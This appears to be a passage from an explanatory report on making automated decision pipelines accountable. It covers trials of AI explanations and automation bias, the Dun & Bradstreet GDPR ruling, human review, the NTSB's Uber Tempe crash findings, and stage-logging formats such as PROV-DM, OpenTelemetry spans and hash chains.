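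Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice barely affected them, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. That is plausible, since medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. However, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. They also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a separate trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

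*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a trial in which 101 radiologists assessed 20 cases each. Those who saw step-by-step written reasoning from the language model GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists identify errors. These results don't show whether the written reasoning matches the model's own processing.

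Their figures on wrong advice don't support that very well. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the brief answer. With a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, they followed it 80.0% of the time. Some of the overall gain may have come from the model being more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases right) than when it answered briefly (75%), although the advantage remained after adjusting for this. The step-by-step version was wrong in only four cases, too few to show how well radiologists catch errors.

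Trials on other tasks mostly show the same pattern:

- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.
- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They switched 73.3% of the time when it was wrong.
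- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that text increased people's reliance on the AI without a meaningful gain in accuracy.
- *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), which is closest to the bank's case because it used Shapley values, recorded 3,735 interactions between people and AI. The explanations made analysts more confident but did not improve their performance.

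Explanations did help in some studies. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones.

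Explanations can therefore help, especially experts who can check them against the case itself. A dermatologist can compare an explanation with the photograph, but a loan officer who sees a score and "income too low", without the payslip or the 310, has nothing to compare it with. Showing people more of the intermediate results does not always help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also tested advice that gave a separate result for each type of input, and people then overrode wrong advice less often.

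### The customer refused a ten-euro contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on how much a person can demand to know about an automated refusal. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, which had found her not creditworthy.

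The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to provide it, and the firm objected that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but the firm provided nothing more, and CK went to a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling.

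That court also noticed that the information CK had received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit, whereas the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The firm's information apparently did not accurately reflect the decision. A court-appointed expert listed what CK would need: the data about her that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

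On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data Dun & Bradstreet used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that a counterfactual might meet it by telling her how far different data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirms that the score she received differs from the one behind the refusal, the firm must also explain how it reached the score behind the refusal.

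A firm that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases. According to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen, that provision is still in the statute, but Austrian authorities and courts may no longer apply it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, calls the ruling a first step because consumers still can't require the agencies to tell them directly how much weight each piece of data carries.

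The ruling is not a reason to stop keeping stage records, even though a description of every step would not satisfy it. The Court was deciding what a firm must tell a customer, who needs to understand the refusal well enough to contest it. An investigator has to establish whether the firm's explanation is true, and the expert's list is a better guide for that than the ruling. The word "actually" in the holding also supports keeping records, because without evidence of what happened in CK's case, a firm can describe only the procedure it normally applies.

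The Court pointed out that the GDPR separately lets people see the data an organization holds about them and check that they are correct. This right may be more useful to the loan applicant than the right to an explanation, because a request under it should produce the 310, if the bank kept it. Her right to an explanation is also less certain, because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and the bank could argue that the loan officer made this one. The EU's AI Act contains a further right to explanation.

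### Working from a trace to an explanation and back

A firm that keeps a good trace can write the short explanation from it. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) sets out a method for doing this by computer. Engineers first decide which explanations the system will have to give. They then make sure that its records contain the information each one needs, in a predictable arrangement, so that a program can find it and fill in the text. From the loan's trace, such a program could produce this letter:

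"We read your monthly income from your payslip as 310 euros. At that income our model estimates a 67% chance of default, and our limit is 30%. With no missed payments, you would need an income of about 2,050 euros."

The letter is short enough for the applicant, and its first sentence reveals the error. No one could have written it if the bank had logged only the final probability. If a stage is a large neural network, the trace alone won't explain its result, but an analyst who can rerun that stage with altered inputs can still compute an attribution or a counterfactual months later.

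Reconstructing the trace from the explanation is much harder. "Income too low" fits every income below the limit. An exact attribution is more informative. Anyone who knows the weight of 0.9 and the average of 2.5 can calculate from the contribution of 1.971 that the model received 2.5 − 1.971 / 0.9 = 0.31, or 310 euros. The calculation can't go back further than the scoring model's input, because all four histories in the earlier table lead to the same number. It also assumes that the attribution describes the bank's actual decision. For example, working backwards from the score that Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK would have led to a customer with very good credit.

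## Stage records compared with human review

The refused applicant could also ask for a person to look at her case again. Human review means someone has the power and the duty to check, correct or stop what a system does. Unlike a stage record, which is only evidence about a decision, a reviewer can change it. But the loan officer who signed the refusal was already a human reviewer, and she let the misread payslip through.

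### Forms of human review

Organizations put people at different points in a pipeline. A loan officer has to approve a decision before it takes effect. A safety driver in a self-driving test car watches the system and intervenes if it goes wrong. A complaints department looks at a decision only after someone objects to it.

| Form | Time it presupposes | Information it presupposes | Authority it presupposes |
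|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The decision can wait while someone studies the case | The case itself, as well as the proposed result | Power to refuse the result |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | Enough warning to notice a problem and act before harm occurs | A live view of the situation and of what the system is doing | Controls that override the system at once |
| Review after a complaint | Days or weeks, though the harm may already have happened | What the system received and did at the time | Power to reverse the decision and put things right |

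Review after a complaint allows the most time, but it starts only if the affected person suspects a mistake. It also relies most on records, because the bank may have replaced its document reader by the time she complains.

Reviewers with formal authority to override an AI system may have little ability to use it in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for effective oversight, including that reviewers know they may override the system and that doing so doesn't hurt their careers when the employer measures how many cases they complete. They also need training that includes cases where the system is known to be wrong, and information about the system's confidence, the main factors behind its result and its limits. Stage records can supply some of that information, but they can't give the loan officer more time per case or protect her from a manager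 who wants cases finished quickly.

### The argument that review is weak without stage records

The argument has three premises: a reviewer sees mostly the output, people tend to defer to automated advice, and an error at an early stage can look normal at the end. A simple formula shows how they combine:

share of errors caught = *q* × *d*

Here *q* is the share of errors that a reviewer could recognize from what she sees, and *d* is the share of those that she recognizes and corrects. As an invented example, suppose the loan officer could recognize 40% of the pipeline's errors from the score and the stated reason, and corrects half of those. She then catches 20% of all errors. If stage records raised *q* to 90% and *d* stayed the same, she would catch 45%. But if she corrects only one in ten of the errors she could recognize, the same records raise the share she catches from 4% to 9%. The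 first and third premises concern *q*, which records can improve, while deference lowers *d*.

### What the reviewer sees

In many workplaces the first premise is true by design. A bank uses a scoring model so that its officers don't have to work through every application from the beginning, and it shows them a score for the same reason. Firms may have little else to show. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group from banks, technology firms and universities discussed firms' limited view of how their suppliers design models and update them, sometimes at short notice.

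The premise is false for a reviewer who has the original material and time to study it. A radiologist can look at the scan. A loan officer who saw 3,100 euros on the payslip would know that "income too low" was wrong, without any record of the 310. A bank could therefore improve her review considerably by showing her the payslip. A stage record would help her find the fault faster and show which part of the pipeline to repair.

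### Whether people defer to automated advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether this bias affects people trained to question AI. The 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for those with error-free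 suggestions. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That gap probably overstates the bias. The comparison group had correct advice in all six cases, so a physician who ignored every wrong suggestion would still have lacked correct advice in three of them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer.

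An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

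In both studies the reviewers had the whole case in front of them, so a lack of information can't explain why they followed wrong advice. This is a reason to doubt that stage records would fix human review. The trials of output explanations suggest the same caution, since explanations often made wrong advice more persuasive.

Records might still help by making checks easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A loan officer can compare an income of 310 with a payslip in seconds, but is unlikely to check a default probability of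 0.673 by calculating it by hand.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also provides evidence against a general tendency to defer. Members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI system in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. A reviewer who did the same would spoil good decisions as well as fail to correct bad ones. The experiment did not test whether people notice problems that the system fails to flag, as a safety driver must.

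The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had little reason to examine the advice carefully. Three studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four studies that found none also involved experts doing such tasks. Outside the laboratory, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier practice, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

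Interventions can also reduce deference. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which again came with wrong suggestions. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each suggestion, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgments of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings and traffic lights showed them which suggestions needed attention. A trace could direct reviewers' attention in a similar way if software marked the one stage whose result looked doubtful, but reviewers might well ignore a long log with no marks.

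The evidence suggests that people defer to the AI often enough to make a signature poor proof of a check, but the rate varies widely with the task, the person and the effort required. Deference is a particular problem when the AI agrees with the reviewer. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites work estimating that clinicians wrongly take the AI's agreement as confirmation in 5% to 30% of decisions. Similarly, if a loan officer already suspects that an applicant is a poor risk, a high default probability gives her little reason to open the payslip.

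### Errors that look normal at the end

A refusal and a default probability of 0.673 are both ordinary results for a bank, so neither gives a reviewer reason to suspect that a document reader dropped a zero. Some early errors don't affect the result, as when the dashboard system's first stage failed and the final answer was still right. A reviewer who saw only such answers would rightly approve them, but would not learn of a fault that could make the next answer wrong.

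One objection is that serious errors tend to be noticeable. An experienced officer who saw that an applicant with a job earned only 310 euros a month might ask about it. Another is that a bank can find recurring faults without examining individual cases. If the document reader often dropped zeros, refusals would rise, and a manager who watched the refusal rate would notice. However, the rise wouldn't show which stage had changed, and a fault that affected one applicant in a thousand would barely move the rate, so watching it would do little to help that applicant.

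### Green's critique of oversight policies

Governments have often responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without addressing their problems. Vendors can then shift responsibility to the agency, which can shift it to the official who signs.

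Green doubts that training or better screen designs would solve this. He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification.

Much of the recent evidence shows reviewers performing better than Green's first claim suggests, particularly when experts do familiar work and something prompts them to look twice. His second claim can hold even if reviewers sometimes succeed, as long as agencies rely on a safeguard they have never tested. A rule that a person must sign makes that easy. The same criticism could apply to stage records, since a bank that logged every stage but never read the logs would have a reassuring policy without making better decisions.

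Stage records could still supply the evidence that Green wants from agencies. If an agency records what the system recommended, what the official saw and what she decided, it can count how often she corrected the system's errors and how often she introduced her own.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash largely from data that the car recorded.

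The software was a modular pipeline whose perception stage classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Path prediction used the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, but Uber had designed the software to drop this history whenever the classification changed. When an object's classification changed repeatedly, the software kept losing the evidence that the object was moving across the road.

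| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser sensor) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, no tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
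| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, no tracking history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could have predicted that she was crossing only from her observed movement, after continuously classifying her as a pedestrian.

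At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would require harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it feared false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began. When the delay ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded the alert and planned only to slow gradually. It did not brake hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

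The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact, slightly before the radar first detected the woman, and looked up again about one second before impact. The operator's phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking towards the place where she had put the phone.

An alert 0.2 seconds before a collision comes too late to use, but the operator didn't need one to do her job, which was to watch the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that a supervisor is helpless without stage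 records, since this operator could have prevented the death by watching the road.

The operator could not have told the investigators why the car failed to brake. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, but not the system's changing classifications of the pedestrian. From the driver's seat, a failed sensor, a wrong prediction and a delayed brake would all have looked the same, because the car would have kept going in each case. The recorded stages showed that the sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time and reported no failure. The faults lay in the classification, in the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and in the restrictions on emergency braking.

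The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no entries or alerts at that time.

Investigators could check some of this evidence independently. Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's speed and other movements, and these records agreed with Uber's data. No second device had recorded the classifications or predicted paths, so the NTSB relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied for those. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division as a member of the group that examined the automation. Nothing suggests that the data were false, and they reflected poorly on the company.

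Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the radars might interfere with each other. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated the crash with those functions on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement based on the recordings. In the simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

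None of these records prevented the crash. The car stored its changing classifications, but nobody was reading them, and nobody was watching the footage from the camera that faced the operator. On an earlier loop of the same route, about 23 minutes before the crash, that camera had filmed her looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Uber's supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed such videos. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, so earlier logs may well have contained the same loss of tracking history. Five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped using a second operator, whose job had been to note information about the system and its surroundings.

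Uber's repairs closely matched the recorded faults. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber also phased out the braking delay, let the car brake hard to reduce an unavoidable impact, and left Volvo's safety functions on.

Investigations of automated driving have changed since then. In 2019 the NTSB wrote that every production vehicle on public roads needed a human to monitor it or take over. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, and when one crashes there is no driver to interview or blame, so investigators depend on what the vehicle recorded and on any remote staff who were involved. Since 2021, US regulators have also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, so an inquiry can start from a company's report instead of news of a death.

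### Financial regulators' doubts

Banks face a different version of the problem, because an AI agent can take far more steps than a person can approve. Suppose a bank's agents handle 2,000 loan applications a day in 40 steps each. If employees spent 30 seconds on each step, which is rather short for a serious check, they would need about 667 hours to approve one day's work, or an eight-hour day for about 83 people.

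In 2026 financial regulators began to say openly that they could not rely on such approval. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important that firms keep overall accountability. On 10 June the FSB proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that use AI. *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (The Asian Banker) reported that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations on oversight.

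Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was more direct on 30 June in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech about AI agents in markets, payments and cyber risk at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, quotes her as calling reliance on a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic". Seers describes the speech as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient. Breeden's remark concerns approval of every action, so it leaves room for human approval of large loans or unusual payments.

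Regulators and firms have not settled on what should replace it. At roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants wanted more testing, more monitoring and firmer limits on the outcomes of whole systems. They thought the traditional approach of trying to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs was untenable for complex AI. Relying on these measures instead would make stage records less important. A member of the Bank's AI consortium argued almost the opposite in February 2026, suggesting that firms may have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs, as errors become more numerous and harder to detect. Both views came from industry and its advisers and were not the Bank's policy.

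A stage record doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of a large model, which the roundtable participants reasonably consider difficult. Software can compare the income the document reader produced with the figure on a bank statement without anyone knowing how the reader works. Monitoring only the outcomes would avoid the expense of that comparison, but it would miss the problem with the applicant's payslip because her refusal looks like any other.

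### How review and records depend on each other

A person or another program has to read a stage record in time and have the power to act on it, whether that means refusing a loan, stopping a car or answering a complaint. Human reviewers also need records. Omeljančiuk and colleagues include traceability among their five requirements for meaningful human control of medical AI, alongside the primacy of clinical judgment and the clinician's authority over the decision. A clinician who has authority but cannot trace a recommendation can overrule it only on her own judgment of the case. That may be enough for an expert with the patient in the room, but it is rarely enough for a complaints officer who opens the file six weeks later.

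Records can also show whether the loan officer is really reviewing the system's recommendations. The bank could count how often she departs from them, but a low rate wouldn't prove that she is careless, since the system may usually be right. To find out, the bank could slip 50 applications with known errors into her queue. If she caught 30, the bank could estimate that she catches 60% of such errors. That estimate would be some of the evidence that Green asks agencies to produce.

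Uber connected the two measures after the crash in Tempe. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a new camera that tracked the driver's gaze. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system alerted her immediately and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the recording.

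## Recording stages: logs, provenance graphs and replay

Most stage records come from code outside the model. An engineer adds code that saves a copy of each result as it passes from one stage to the next. This works even for a document reader that the bank bought and cannot inspect, though the copies don't show what happened inside it.

### Recording one run

The program that receives an application gives the run an identifier, such as A-2041, and every later stage passes it on with the data. Each stage also gets its own identifier. If a stage loses the run's identifier, the bank has to match that stage's record to an application by time and content, which soon becomes guesswork with 2,000 applications a day.

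Code on both sides of each boundary should then save the input and the result. Suppose the reader correctly outputs an income of 3,100, but another program wrongly divides it by ten before it reaches the scoring model. If only the reader saves the income, the trace shows 3,100 followed by a default probability of 0.673, and the scoring model looks faulty. If the scoring model also saves the income it received, the trace shows that 3,100 left the reader and 310 reached the scoring model, so the fault must lie between them.

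Versions and settings are easy to forget because they change separately from the data. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the underwriters later consider unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank would need to know which model version, prompt templates and generation settings were in use at the time. It would also need the state of its feature flags, which release a new version to some users before others, and a record of any emergency fixes and who approved them. The paper notes that such information is often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. It is much easier for each stage to record its own version and settings as it runs.

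Recording the input of a language model inside an agent takes more care, because other software assembles each request from instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and retrieved documents, and shortens it when it gets too long. *ContextPipe* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that logs this assembly. In the paper's sample trace, the software cleared five old tool results, which cut that part of the request from 3,200 tokens to 850 (a token is a word or part of a word), and moved three large items to disk. If one of the cleared results had been a payslip reading, the agent would have decided without it, even though the reading was still in the conversation log. ContextPipe records every cut, including those its settings blocked, with the reason.

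The last step is to link the records. For the refused applicant, the bank's trace could consist of these four (the details are invented):

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Record 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Document reader | Scoring model | Threshold rule | Loan officer |
| Input | Payslip scan P-77 | Income 310 (record 1); missed payments 0 (customer database) | 0.673 (record 2) | On screen: 0.673 (record 2), "refuse" (record 3), "income too low" |
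| Result | 310 euros a month | 0.673 | Refuse | Signs the refusal |
| Version and settings | Reader 4.2 | Model 2.0; weights 1.0, −0.9 and 0.5 | Rule 7; limit 0.30 | Lending manual, edition 12 |
| Time | 10:14:03 | 10:14:04 | 10:14:04 | 10:31:40 |
| Who acted | Document service | Scoring service | Rule service | Employee E-118 |

An investigator can follow the record numbers back from the signature to the payslip and see the missing zero. Record 4 also shows that the officer's screen did not include the payslip. The figure of zero missed payments, however, came from a database outside the pipeline, so the investigator would need that database's own records to check it.

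### The W3C provenance model

A table works for four stages in a row, but real pipelines branch. One payslip may feed a loan decision, a fraud check and a credit-card offer. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV-DM, a general way to describe such connections. It represents the history of a piece of data as a graph with three kinds of nodes. Entities are things, such as the payslip scan or the income figure. Activities are events that use or produce entities, such as reading the payslip. Agents are the people, organizations or programs responsible for activities, a broader meaning than in "AI agent".

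Named arrows connect the nodes, and most of them point back in time. Part of the loan's graph would look like this:

- probability 0.673 → *wasGeneratedBy* → scoring
- scoring → *used* → income 310
- income 310 → *wasGeneratedBy* → reading
- reading → *used* → payslip scan P-77
- reading → *wasAssociatedWith* → document reader 4.2

The arrows lead from the probability back to the payslip, but the bank can also follow them in the other direction. If it discovers that reader 4.2 sometimes drops a zero, it can find every income figure that version produced and list all the decisions that used one. Customers who never complained would then get their cases corrected too.

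Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, criticizes PROV-DM for leaving out much of what an investigator needs. PROV-DM has no standard place for the quality of a decision or for a person's override, and no classes for the motives behind an action. Engineers still have to write the code that produces the graph. The criticism is fair, though Solozobov is promoting a rival format. PROV-DM does let users add custom attributes, so a bank could attach a loan officer's reasons to her signature. But another bank would probably record them differently, so a regulator could not easily search both banks' records.

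### OpenTelemetry and AI agents

Companies that run large websites have long needed to find out which of their many programs made a page slow. Many use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for this monitoring. An OpenTelemetry trace is a tree of spans, each describing one operation with its start time, end time and a set of named fields.

The project has been drafting conventions for AI systems, so that different products use the same names for the same operations. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the result for a coding assistant. A span named `invoke_agent` covers the whole task. Below it are a `chat` span for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each use of a tool. If the bank used an agent for its loans, a trace might look like this:

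- `invoke_agent` loan_assistant, 9.4 seconds
  - `chat`, 2.1 seconds
  - `execute_tool` read_payslip, 0.8 seconds
  - `chat`, 2.6 seconds
  - `execute_tool` score_applicant, 0.1 seconds
  - `chat`, 3.5 seconds

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields for such spans, including the agent's name and version, the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words), the random seed and the number of tokens. The model that the program requested and the model that responded have separate fields, because a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" can be served by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613", and an investigator needs the dated name.

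By default, the trace would not contain the 310. It would show that read_payslip ran for 0.8 seconds without an error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says recording software should not save instructions, messages or model outputs unless the user switches this on, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results, the text of search queries and the lists of documents returned are also optional. A firm can leave this content out, store it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only references in the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, partly because the firm can then restrict who reads it. The conventions did not yet define a common way to write the references, but listed this as still to do.

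A busy service may also keep only a sample of its traces. An engineer looking for a slow tool can use any hundred slow runs, but the applicant needs the trace of her own case, and a bank that kept one trace in a hundred would almost certainly not have it. The conventions partly allow for this. If a firm has set up separate storage, its software should send the content there whether or not the trace is in the sample.

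The field names may still change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A bank that wants to compare traces from different years should therefore record which version it used.

Suppliers have adopted the format anyway. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform in October 2026 as a public beta, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Much of the remaining work is connecting each new agent framework, the software on which developers build agents. This takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has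 been testing whether a team of AI agents can write most of the recording code. A program checks the resulting traces against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

A trace covers only the operations that have recording code. Many firms send all their model requests through one server, called a gateway, and record them there. Wang points out that a gateway misses planning, searches and tool calls inside the application. For the loan agent, it might record all three calls to the model but neither of the tools it used. The spans also don't reveal a model's private reasoning, and they have no standard field for who set the limit at 0.30.

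### The Decision Event Schema

Solozobov's Decision Event Schema, proposed in April 2026, is designed to hold the whole history of a decision in one file. Solozobov argues that firms scatter this history across four layers of software that don't share a format. One layer runs the models, another applies rules, a third handles exchanges between systems, and the fourth holds governance information such as overrides by staff. Solozobov compared more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all four layers.

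The schema is a template for a structured text file. Each file describes one decision in six groups of fields. The bank could fill them in like this:

| Group | Contents | In the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs, with their sources and versions | Income 310, from reader 4.2 |
| Decision logic | Models and rules used, and the output | 0.673; rule 7; refuse |
| Decision boundary | Systems that supplied or will use the result | Document reader; letter service |
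| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness of the data, alerts | All expected inputs present |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the result, who and why | No override |
| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, hash, level of detail | 10:14:04; number 88,213; full |

The quality indicators would not flag this loan, because all the expected inputs were present, even though one was wrong. The schema requires the identity and reasons of anyone who changes an automated decision, but the loan officer agreed with the refusal, so her name isn't required. The bank could close this gap in the override record by recording her signature as a separate human decision, for which the schema always requires a name and a reason.

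Recording everything about every decision would slow down a fast system, so the schema offers three levels of detail.

| Level | Contents | Estimated size of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Ten required fields | 200 to 500 bytes |
| Sampled | Also the inputs and a shortened account of the logic | 2 to 5 kilobytes |
| Full | All six groups | 5 to 20 kilobytes |

The ten required fields are the schema's version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether anyone overrode it, the time, the sequence number, the hash chain and the level of detail. A lightweight record of the loan would therefore contain the refusal but not the income. Solozobov suggests choosing the level of detail based on the decision's risk or on alerts raised during it. This works badly for unnoticed errors, because a refusal based on a misread payslip raises no alert. But Solozobov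 recommends at least the middle level for every decision by a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

If a stage is a neural network, the schema records its inputs, version, output and confidence, but not how the network got from the inputs to the output. The schema doesn't cover systems that generate open-ended text or continuously control a machine, which excludes many agents and the steering of a car. Solozobov also concedes that staff could end up filling in the fields as a ritual, as happens with other paperwork.

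### Proving that nobody has changed a record

The bank controls its own logs. After a complaint, an employee could change the 310 in record 1 to 3,100 and blame the scoring model's supplier. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any amount of data into a number of fixed length and gives a different number if even one character of the data changes. Each record gets a hash computed from its own contents and from the previous hash:

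*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record(*i*))

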